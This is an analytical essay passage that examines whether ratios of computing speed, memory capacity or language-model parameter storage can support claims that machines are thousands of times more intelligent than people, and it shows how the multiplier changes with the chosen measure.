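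Estimates of the brain's computing speed still vary widely. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, simulated small groups of neurons arranged on a sphere and calculated how much information the neurons' repeating patterns of activity could process. They estimated that the whole brain can perform 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which they equate with about 78,000 modern graphics chips. That is more than 6,000 times the amount that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough.

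### One machine, many multipliers

The table divides the speed of a hypothetical computer, 10¹⁸ operations a second, by each estimate. It adds one estimate, an upper figure of 10¹⁷ that *Artificial Stupidity* reports. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based that figure on the number of synapses, the junctions between neurons.

| Basis of the estimate | Brain's operations per second | Multiplier for the same computer |
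|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled by neurons (lowest figure) | 10¹² | 1,000,000 |
| Retina, scaled by neurons (Moravec's early figure) | 10¹³ | 100,000 |
| Retina, scaled by size | 10¹⁴ | 10,000 |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" enough | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 |
| Work of the brain's regions (Kurzweil, 2005) | 10¹⁶ | 100 |
| Synapses (Bostrom's upper figure) | 10¹⁷ | 10 |
| Spheres of simulated neurons | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 0.16 |
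| Carlsmith's level that is unlikely to fall short | 10²¹ | 0.001 |

The same computer is a million times as intelligent as a person in the top row of the table and a thousandth as intelligent in the bottom row. Even within the range that Carlsmith found plausible, the multiplier could be anything from 10 to 100,000. When Kurzweil lowered his estimate from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴, every computer became a hundred times as intelligent by this method, although the computers themselves had not changed.

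The rows measure different things. Moravec counted computer instructions, Kurzweil counted calculations at connections, and Carlsmith counted steps of arithmetic. Carlsmith also asked how much computation would be *enough* to match the brain at its tasks, which might be much less than the brain performs if the program were ingenious. Dividing the computer's speed by his figure gives a rough estimate of how many programs as capable as a human brain it could run at once, if someone had written such a program.

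### Kurzweil's billion

Kurzweil's forecasts use this kind of division. In a timeline that *Computerwoche* printed, he expected that by 2030 $1,000 would buy a computer a thousand times more powerful than the human brain. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast for 2045 that "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind Kurzweil's figure of a billion. Kurzweil expected the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, and a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, though the book's appendix puts that price at about 2049. A trillion dollars is a billion times a thousand dollars, so each year's new computers would perform 10³⁵ calculations per second. He assumed ten billion human brains performing 10¹⁶ calculations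 per second each, or 10²⁶ altogether. Dividing 10³⁵ by 10²⁶ gives a billion.

The calculation therefore compares one year's production of computers with the whole human race. If people shared the machines equally, each person would have the computing power of a billion brains. The calculation measures only computing power, and Kurzweil calls the result intelligence. If he had used his later estimate of 10¹⁴ for a brain, the same machines would have made us a hundred billion times as intelligent by this measure.

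AI Impacts questions why the great disruption should require a factor of a billion. By Kurzweil's figures, the computers produced in a single year would match the computing power of all human brains by the early 2030s, but he judged that this would not yet change enough. If computing power equal to that of the entire human race is not a profound expansion of intelligence, it is unclear what the ratio measures.

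### Counting neurons

Neuron counts give a multiplier without any estimate of operations. People have about 86 billion neurons, and Moravec estimated that insects have about a hundred thousand, so by this measure a person would be 860,000 times as intelligent as an insect. The investor Masayoshi Son likes to use goldfish in a comparison. If a goldfish has ten million neurons, a round guess for a small fish, a person would be 8,600 times as intelligent as a goldfish.

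These numbers are less plausible for larger animals such as elephants. In 2014 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, which by this method makes it three times as intelligent as a human. Good made a similar point about whales, as a joke.

Nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, so we could count only the neurons in the cerebral cortex instead. An elephant has about 5.6 billion of these and a person about 16 billion, which would make the person about three times as intelligent. This correction is reasonable, but we made it because we already knew that people are more intelligent than elephants. If we did not already know how intelligent a machine was, we would have no such guide to which of its parts to count.

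Counting parts also leaves out what the parts are doing. For example, a patient has as many neurons under general anaesthetic as when she is awake, but the neurons' activity is different.

### Ten bits per second

Another approach measures the brain's output instead of its parts. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. Their simplest example is a skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

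Finger speed does not seem to limit the typist's rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorized a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second. The rates for all the activities that Zheng and Meister list range from about 5 to 50 bits a second.

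The method counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) uses the example of typing, where pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key a little harder does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument nearly airtight for conscious tasks (Zimmer, 2024).

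Because the human figure is so small, enormous multipliers are easy to get. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second carries ten million times as much information as a person can act on, yet nobody considers the connection intelligent. A chatbot that wrote 12,000 words a minute would produce a hundred times as many bits per second as the typist, whether its essays were good or bad. Ashby's measure had the same weakness.

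The multiplier also depends on whether we measure a person's sensory input or behavioural output. Zheng and Meister estimate that our senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times the 10 bits per second we express in behaviour. A machine that processed a trillion bits per second would be a thousand times faster than a person by the first measure and a hundred billion times faster by the second. A single neuron in the cortex also transmits about 10 bits per second, yet the brain has 86 billion neurons, so output does not rise in proportion to hardware.

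### From speed to intelligence

Even if these disputes were settled, a computer that performs a thousand times as many operations as a brain may still do nothing intelligent. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, 400 times the amount that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain. Nobody could get it to do the work of even one person, because nobody had the software. A brain-like program also needs enough memory. One researcher who simulated a brain could not store the strengths of all its connections, and had to generate its anatomy again at every step.

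Even when a program works, running it faster can add little to what it can do. A thief who has time to try a thousand combinations can open any lock with three dials of ten digits. A machine that works a thousand times as fast can try a million combinations in the same time, which is enough for six dials, and one that works a million times as fast can open a lock with nine. A locksmith who understands the mechanism may be able to open the lock without trying any combinations.

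A large advantage in computing speed can produce only a small advantage in chess results. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while a good human player considers a few hundred at most, yet Deep Blue won its 1997 match against the world champion Garry Kasparov by a single point.

The philosopher John Searle objected to inferring intelligence from speed at all. Reviewing an earlier book of Kurzweil's in The New York Review of Books in April 1999, he argued that the word "intelligence" has two senses. In the psychological sense, Searle is more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes that the dog lacks. A pocket calculator has no mental processes, so it has no intelligence in this sense. In the other sense, which he called metaphorical, a calculator is more intelligent than a person at arithmetic because it gives better results. He thought Kurzweil shifted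 from one sense to the other.

Searle supported this with a thought experiment about a man who doesn't know how to play chess. The man sits in a locked room and receives symbols that, unknown to him, stand for positions on a board. He looks up each one in a rule book and passes out the symbols the book prescribes. With a good enough rule book he wins, but he still understands nothing about chess. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand chess merely by running a program, and a faster computer only manipulates symbols faster. If the machine has no intelligence in the psychological sense, making it a thousand times faster does not give it any.

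Kurzweil answered in The New York Review of Books the following month that he had never thought speed was enough. He called computing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and said people would learn how to organize it by studying the brain in microscopic detail. He also argued that the man in the room is only one component and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons does. Searle replied that if the man cannot get from symbols to their meanings, the whole system cannot either.

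Searle and Kurzweil's dispute about understanding is still open, but we can judge the multiplier without settling it. Searle was willing to assume that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, so anyone who uses "more intelligent" to mean "gets better results" can accept Searle's whole argument and still call the machines more intelligent. Kurzweil's concession that intelligence needs both speed and the right program is more damaging to the multiplier, because it means that a ratio of speeds alone cannot give us a ratio of intelligence.

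Kurzweil's letter also contains the best argument for taking speed seriously. He remarked that a man following a conversation program by hand would need millions of years to answer, and the people waiting would die long before he finished. Even the right program is therefore useful only if it runs fast enough.

Computing power can also help to produce the program. In machine learning, developers repeatedly run a system on examples and adjust it until it performs well. Carlsmith cites an estimate that training an image classifier took a billion times as much computation as using it to classify one picture. More computing power may well lead to more intelligent machines, but it does not follow that a thousand times the computation leads to a thousand times the intelligence.

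### A thousand hours in one

"A thousand times more intelligent" has a clear meaning if it describes the same program running a thousand times as fast. The machine then does a thousand times as much thinking of the same kind per hour. A program that thought exactly as a good engineer does would get through a year of her thinking in under nine hours. Bostrom calls such a system a speed superintelligence, and it could be very powerful. But the added speed would not change the kind of thinking it does, and Vinge warned that a dog's mind run at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight.

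Kurzweil sometimes distinguished between intelligence and speed. In a passage quoted in *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than scientists today and working a thousand times faster. He wrote that a year would be like a millennium to them and that an hour would bring a century of progress. The millennium follows from the speed alone, but the century seems to come from multiplying by a thousand again for intelligence, since a million hours is about 114 years. So although he listed intelligence separately, he appears to have counted it as more speed.

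Hardware that performs a thousand times as many operations per second might run one mind a thousand times as fast or a thousand minds at the ordinary pace. Either arrangement would work equally well for checking a thousand separate calculations. But if every step of a proof depends on the one before, a thousand mathematicians with an hour each could not replace one mathematician with a thousand hours. Good's distinction between fast parts and many parts matters here too, and it is lost in a total of operations per second.

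Faster thinking also does not speed up the rest of the world. A chemist who thought a thousand times as fast could plan her next experiment almost at once, but if the reaction took eight hours, the wait for the result would feel to her like eleven months.

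## Measuring intelligence by stored information

The newspaper that called EDSAC "25 times smarter" got that number by dividing one machine's storage by another's. Storage has a true zero, so dividing a machine's storage by a person's also gives a meaningful ratio, if we know how many bits each can hold.

Manufacturers state how much data a machine can store. A one-terabyte disk holds a trillion bytes of eight bits each, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Human memory capacity has to be estimated, and the published estimates differ by a factor of nearly 300 billion.

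### Estimates of human memory

The largest estimate comes from a book by John von Neumann, published in 1958, the year after he died. He estimated that a nerve cell takes in about 14 distinct impressions a second and counted each as a bit. He assumed ten billion nerve cells and a life of 60 years, or about two billion seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits.

This figure is the total number of signals that arrive, so it measures memory only if the brain keeps them all. Von Neumann assumed that it does, because he thought there was some evidence that people never truly forget and that old impressions only move away from the centre of attention. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, considers the figure almost certainly too high, because someone who stares at an office wall all afternoon receives billions of signals but has little to remember afterwards.

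The psychologist Thomas Landauer used what people can show they remember to estimate how much information they store. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) gives several estimates of around 10⁹ bits. According to Merkle, Landauer's main method was to analyse experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and took a test minutes or days later.

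The tests were often multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could help. In one such experiment, the psychologist Lionel Standing and two colleagues showed people 2,560 photographs for five or ten seconds each. When the viewers later saw pairs of photographs, one old and one new, they picked the old one about 90 per cent of the time.

People can guess some answers without having seen the material, so Landauer often used the difference in score between a group that had studied it and a group that had not. He converted what people retained into bits and divided by the time they had spent studying. The rate was close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, a person would store somewhat more than 10⁹ bits in a lifetime, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thinks this is probably right to within a factor of ten, though it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

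A third approach is to examine synapses, whose strengths change as an animal learns. Larger synapses are stronger, so the number of sizes that can be told apart limits how much information each synapse can store. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues estimated that number for the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015). They found places where a fibre from one neuron made two synapses on the same branch of another. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes showed how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size.

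The two synapses in a pair typically differed in size by only about 8 per cent. The largest synapses were 60 times the size of the smallest, so about 26 sizes could be distinguished within that range. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits. The sample was small, 20 pairs from three rats, but Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed data from the original study with a different statistical method and got a similar result of 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

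The human brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 or more connections each, according to Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*. At 1,000 connections each, that makes 10¹⁴ synapses, which could store 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes, if human synapses are like a rat's.

The better-known figure for the brain's capacity, "at least a petabyte" (8 × 10¹⁵ bits), is much higher. Bartol's co-author Terry Sejnowski gave it in the Salk Institute's press release about their study, *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016). At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain would need 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses to store that much, more than the highest count Merkle reports.

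The "10 times" in the headline is also doubtful. Bartol said that there were ten times as many synapse sizes as people had thought, but that does not mean a synapse stores ten times as many bits. The release gives the earlier estimate as one or two bits per synapse, so 4.7 bits is between two and five times as many.

Even a correct count of synapse sizes gives only an upper limit on the information a brain can retrieve. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that an ideal observer inspecting every synapse could read all the stored bits, but the brain must retrieve them through neural firing. Synapses transmit unreliably, and Bartol and colleagues note that a single signal is not enough to read a synapse's strength. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) reports that no framework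 existed for measuring the information in a network's connections, and develops one for a simplified type of network.

### A one-terabyte disk

The one-terabyte disk holds 8,000 times as much as a person by Landauer's figure, about a sixtieth as much by the synapse calculation, and about one 35-millionth as much by von Neumann's figure. A writer could therefore call the disk "thousands of times" better than a human memory, or argue that human memory is far larger, by choosing the estimate that supports the claim.

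The three estimates differ so much because they measure different things. Von Neumann added up everything that reaches the brain, Landauer estimated how much stays there, and the synapse calculation estimates how much could fit. The disk's 8 × 10¹² bits are also a capacity, so the synapse calculation is the fairest match for them. Dividing the disk's capacity by Landauer's figure compares what the disk could hold with what a person has actually retained, so even an empty disk scores 8,000.

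Landauer warned against this reading in the title of a later paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). But for some purposes, what people remember is the right thing to measure. One question he hoped to help answer was how much a robot would need to know to match a person. His estimate seems the best guide to how much a person knows, because it is the only one of the three based on tests of people's memories.

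### What a model's parameters hold

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters. The size of the parameter file is known, but it is not a measure of how much of the training text the model has retained. Several groups have therefore tried to measure how many bits each parameter can store.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random sequences of tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text. The models could only memorize these sequences, because no rule helps to predict them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048. Picking one token from the list takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits.

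After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down each sequence using the model's predictions. If a 704-bit sequence now took only 100 bits, the model had stored the other 604. As they added sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which they took as the model's capacity. Doubling the number of bits used to represent each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra space went unused.

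Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier used facts instead of random tokens. They invented biographies of people with randomly chosen birthdays, universities and employers, trained models on them, and calculated how many bits each model must have stored to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did. The models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. When the training data contained seven parts junk text to one part useful text, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20.

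More recent results show that there is no single figure for all models:

- Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token test on a small model and got 3.95 bits per parameter after long training, but 3.04 after a sixteenth as many steps. Adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a finished model, stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter.
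- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to another family of models and found only 0.78 bits.
- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, found 2.04 to 2.19 bits on their larger sets of facts. This counts every parameter, including the table that represents the vocabulary. Without that table, the number of facts a model could memorize grew much faster than its number of parameters.

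These figures differ by a factor of about five, much less than estimates of human memory do, so we can use them to make a rough estimate for a real model. The smaller version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters and takes up about 32 gigabytes on a disk. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, about a ninth of its file size. At 0.78 bits per parameter, it can store about 6 billion bits. The 3.6 figure comes from experiments on models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model 400 times as large is an extrapolation.

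This model can store between 6 and 29 times as much as a person remembers by Landauer's figure, but at most about one 16,000th of what a brain could hold by the synapse calculation. Meta trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. It can store only about one bit for every 520 of them, so it cannot have kept most of that text word for word.

The largest open model tested in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 3,200 times as much information as Landauer estimated a person remembers. People who still predict that machines will become thousands of times more intelligent than humans must mean something other than storage, because by that measure the prediction has already come true, and cheap disks fulfilled it years earlier.

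### What capacity leaves out

A large storage capacity shows at most that a model has room for knowledge. In the random-token experiments, a model that has filled its parameters with random tokens gets the highest possible score for storage, yet it has learned nothing useful. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also stored the birthdays of thousands of invented people. The experiments used meaningless or invented material because its information content is easy to calculate.

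Some of that capacity may hold copies of the same information. A thousand copies of a novel take up a thousand times as much disk space as one copy, but a reader learns no more from them. Brains also store information redundantly, as Merkle notes, so the number of synapses probably overstates how many different things a person can remember.

Capacity also doesn't measure whether the stored information is true, since a wrong date takes up as much space as the right one. Li has asked successive models about Hackergame, a hacking contest held by a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced an answer that correctly treated the contest as real but included made-up names for its challenges. Li has since tested models on over a thousand factual questions, many very obscure. Across 93 open models, those with more parameters generally answered more questions correctly, which supports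 the idea that the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store. But even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name a little-cited computer scientist's field and give one true detail about their work.

Li's score counts only correct answers, so a model that admits it doesn't know scores no better than one that makes something up. That is reasonable for estimating a model's size, which was his purpose. But a doctor who wants to know the safe dose of a drug would much prefer the model that admits it doesn't know.

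Capacity also doesn't measure what Good called the "near magic" of human memory, recalling the right item when it is needed. A good lawyer who read a letter months ago might think of it as soon as she sees a contract that it contradicts. If both documents are stored on a disk, its owner will find the contradiction only by opening both files. How much people seem to remember also depends on how we ask. The people who recognized 90 per cent of the photographs could not have described most of them without a prompt. Similarly, Li warns that some companies train their models to refuse so many questions that the score can fall by tens of percentage points, although the models may still store the facts.

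Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more hardware than it needs to store them. His estimate and the synapse calculation together imply that the brain has room for nearly half a million bits for each bit a person remembers. If Landauer was right, this spare capacity helps people use what they remember, although it would be wasteful in a computer disk.

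Finally, a model may not need to store information that it can work out. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. A model that can multiply may calculate the digits, which a model that cannot multiply would have to memorize.

Basareh and colleagues tested this with facts that followed from one another. In one set, every relation worked in both directions, so if Ann is Ben's sibling, Ben is also Ann's. In another, some facts combined two others. For example, if Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's parent, then Ann is Carl's grandmother. Except in the smallest sets, memorizing these facts took a smaller model than memorizing an equal number of unrelated ones. The models evidently used the connections between the facts and so needed less storage.

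Tan and colleagues found a similar difference between training a model to add three-digit numbers by showing it the correct answers and training it by rewarding it when its own answers were right. At the same accuracy, the model that had seen the answers had stored about three times as much information about its particular training examples. Measured by that information, it would count as about three times as intelligent, although it was no better at addition.

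Extra capacity may even delay learning. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models began to do better on new text only once the training text exceeded their capacity, possibly because a model can memorize each passage separately until it runs out of room and then has to find what the passages have in common.

Developers have also learned to get more ability out of the same number of parameters. Li cites a trend by which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general tests. He found no comparable improvement in the recall of obscure facts, which still depended on the number of parameters. Measured by storage, the newer model would be only a tenth as intelligent as the older one, despite doing equally well on the tests.

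## Why stored information and reasoning do not combine into one number

Asked for 7 × 8 on a test, a child who has memorized the multiplication table and a child who adds up seven eights will both write 56. Their teacher cannot tell from the answers which child remembered and which one worked it out. Better memory and better reasoning both raise a test score, but anyone who wants to add them into a single quantity has to decide how much reasoning a given amount of stored information is worth.

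### A machine that only looks things up

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described the extreme case of this substitution, a machine with a stored response to every possible input. Such a machine could in principle be built, and they pointed out that it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without matching our ordinary idea of thought. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) traces a long philosophical dispute back to this remark.

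The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it and types the second sentence of one chosen at random. When the judge answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It never combines two facts or draws a conclusion, yet it passes an hour-long test. Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them.

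He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The quality of those games is no evidence that the man himself is brilliant.

Block used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, and set aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another, so he wasn't ranking anybody. But his argument makes it hard to calculate a multiplier from test results alone, because a machine that does no reasoning can get the same score as a person who does a lot of it.

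The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubted that the machine is so obviously stupid. Suppose that scientists have a working computer model of a human mind, and that another program calculates all its possible replies in advance and puts them in a table, so nobody has to write them by hand. The table is then a faster version of the model with a shorter life, and McDermott thought that anyone who credits the model with mental states should credit the table with them too. If he is right, somebody can do the reasoning in advance and store it, and inspecting the finished machine may not settle how much of its performance to call reasoning.

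### The size of the table

Block also considered the objection that his machine is impossible to build. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. There are then 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a machine that stored one conversation on each atom would run out of atoms by the sixth sentence.

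Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition and an imaginary counterexample can refute one. Shieber accepted this but thought a small change would save the test. He proposed that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types and its storage does not need to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. A lookup table fails this condition because each extra sentence multiplies its size by 10¹⁵.

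Shieber then argued that a judge can check the condition without opening the machine. If darts land at random on a board and three-quarters of them hit a red patch, the patch probably covers a large part of the board. The same reasoning applies to a machine that answers more than three-quarters of 100 randomly chosen questions sensibly. By Shieber's calculation, a machine that could handle less than half of all possible questions would do that well less than once in about 500 tries. With 1,000 questions, the chance falls to about one in 10²⁷. A table of answers to half of all possible questions would not fit in the universe, so the machine must produce its answers in a more compact way. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) later used the age of the universe to estimate the longest test that a memorizing machine could pass. The limit was so short that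 he thought it incompatible with the idea of a Turing test.

This seems a good answer to Block for practical purposes, since a machine that can talk sensibly for an hour about anything has to construct most of its replies. But the argument only rules out a machine that relies entirely on memory. It doesn't measure how much reasoning went into a particular answer, and a language model that passes may still have memorized many of its best answers.

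### Competence from knowledge

Many AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s readily accepted that a program owed its skill to what people had put into it. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, combined several hundred if-then rules from specialists with a simple procedure for chaining them. Its builders later removed the medical rules and kept the procedure. The empty program could do nothing until somebody gave it new rules, for example about lung disease, which made it competent in that subject.

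Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two leading builders of such programs, drew what they called the knowledge principle from this experience in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). According to the principle, a system performs a task at a high level mainly because of the specific knowledge it can bring to that task, and general reasoning skill contributes much less. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to give stored information most of the weight in a combined score.

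However, Lenat and Feigenbaum counted facts, methods and rules of thumb as knowledge. This makes the principle more plausible, but it also means that equal amounts of knowledge can differ enormously in value. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) estimates that a table of single-digit products takes about 700 bits, and that the rules for using it on longer numbers take about 100 more. Those rules make it possible to multiply numbers of any length, whereas the same 100 bits could instead hold three telephone numbers.

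Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers around both knowledge and inference. The planners set a separate target for each. The inference machine was to perform 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, when computers of the time performed 10,000 to 100,000. The knowledge-base machine was to hold 100 to 1,000 gigabytes.

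Engineers could check either target, and the first implied a multiplier of at least a thousand. The planners did not need to combine the two. A machine that met the speed target but had an empty knowledge base would have had nothing to draw conclusions from, and a full knowledge base without the inference machine would only have returned what people had typed in.

### Crystallised and fluid intelligence

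In the early 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell separated the same two abilities in people. A vocabulary test mainly measures crystallised intelligence, because nobody can work out what "perfidious" means without having met the word. A puzzle that asks for the next shape in an unfamiliar series mainly measures fluid intelligence. Fluid intelligence tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary usually keeps growing until late middle age, so a woman of 60 may know more words than she did at 25 but be slower at the puzzles.

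Cattell thought that people acquire crystallised intelligence by investing fluid intelligence in learning. Among children with similar schooling, those who reason well will then usually end up knowing more, and a large vocabulary is evidence of an able mind. This is why psychologists can average the two abilities in people with little distortion. Someone far ahead on one is seldom far behind on the other, so a different weighting would change most people's rankings only a little.

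Machines don't have to acquire their knowledge that way. An encyclopedia can be copied onto a disk in seconds without making the disk any better at solving puzzles. A machine can therefore be thousands of times ahead of a person in stored information and behind in reasoning, and whether a combined score puts it ahead depends on how the two are weighted.

### Counting knowledge against the machine

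In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet wanted to prevent stored knowledge from being mistaken for intelligence. He argued that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, taking into account a system's prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has already encountered. Roughly, his formula divides the difficulty of the generalizations a system achieves by the prior knowledge and experience it needed.

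Block's machine would score almost zero by this definition, because its programmers supplied every answer. The definition is harder to apply to people, because evolution has also given them knowledge, and nobody knows how much. Chollet suggested comparing people and machines on tasks that require only a few basic ideas that both could start with, such as objects and counting.

Choi also penalizes a system for storage. He takes the logarithm of the number of independent outputs the system can produce and divides it by the length in bits of the system's full description. A table of all products of two numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries, which take 70,000 bits if each needs 7. The method for long multiplication produces the same 10,000 products from 800 bits, so its score is almost 90 times the table's.

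The ratio rewards the right thing in arithmetic, but it is not a usable multiplier, because the same method scores 500 times as high on thousand-digit numbers as on two-digit ones. Choi cares more about whether the score keeps growing than about its value at any point. His values would also make very odd rankings. A single logic gate, a switch that combines two inputs, scores 0.25. By his estimate the brain stores about 10¹⁴ bits, so to match the gate it would need a number of different outputs that takes trillions of digits to write. Choi accepts that general-purpose systems score low on a single subject as a trade-off for their breadth.

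Researchers therefore disagree about whether stored information should raise or lower a machine's score, as well as how much it should count. If a machine stores more but can do no more than before, an average of storage and reasoning goes up, while Choi's and Chollet's scores go down. A model that needs ten times as much knowledge as a person to perform equally well would get a higher score for the extra knowledge under the average, but a lower one under the other two measures.

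### Recall and reasoning in language models

If recall and reasoning used separate parts of a language model, researchers could at least measure each on its own. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove recall and keep reasoning. They looked for components of a model's parameters that had little average effect on its predictions across many texts. They expected these to include the components that store individual passages, since each of those matters only for predicting the passage it stores. When they removed such components from a model with 7 billion parameters, it lost about 97 per cent of its ability to recite passages word for word, but its results on tests of logic, such as working out whether a compound statement is true, hardly changed.

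The separation was incomplete, because the edited model also got worse at recalling facts without a text to consult and at arithmetic, where its scores on some tests fell to about two-thirds of their earlier level. Like the child with the multiplication table, the model may have recalled some answers instead of calculating them. The experiment suggests that recall and reasoning rely on partly different components, but an arithmetic test measures both.

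In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) estimated which training documents had most influenced two models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical problems. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematical problems, they seldom contained the answer. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of one type, and they often showed how to solve such problems, for instance by giving a formula or code.

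The models had therefore stored a method useful for reasoning. This supports Lenat and Feigenbaum's broad sense of "knowledge". It also makes storage and reasoning harder to treat as separate quantities, because a model reasons with some of the bits it stores.

### Four multipliers for one machine

Suppose we ignore that overlap and imagine a machine that stores 10,000 times as much as a person and reasons half as well. Nobody has the ratio scale for reasoning that "half as well" requires, but suppose we had one. We could then combine the two figures in several ordinary ways.

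| Way of combining | Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (10,000 + 0.5) ÷ 2 | about 5,000 |
| Geometric mean | square root of 10,000 × 0.5 | about 71 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 ÷ (1/10,000 + 1/0.5) | about 1 |
| Weaker side only | the smaller of 10,000 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

The same machine is thousands of times as intelligent as a person according to the top row, but only half as intelligent according to the bottom row. With the arithmetic mean, its reasoning hardly matters, and an encyclopedia that stored as much but couldn't reason would also score 5,000. With the geometric mean, doubling the stored information raises the score as much as doubling the reasoning. With the harmonic mean, the stored information hardly matters, and multiplying it by another 10,000 would leave the score at about 1.

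The one respectable argument for choosing among these methods is that the result should be consistent in both directions. If a machine is 71 times as intelligent as a person, the person should be a 71st as intelligent as the machine. Compared with this machine, the person has a 10,000th of the stored information and twice the reasoning ability, and the arithmetic mean of those figures is about 1. By this measure, the machine is 5,000 times as intelligent as the person, yet the person is about as intelligent as the machine. The harmonic mean and the weaker side fail in the same way, and only the geometric mean is consistent. Fleming and Wallace used this kind of argument in 1986 to recommend the geometric mean for summarizing tests of computer speed.

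However, consistency doesn't determine how much weight storage and reasoning should each get. The geometric mean of 71 weights them equally. If reasoning gets 90 per cent of the weight, the multiplier is 1.3, and if storage gets 90 per cent, it is about 3,700. All three figures pass the test of reversal.

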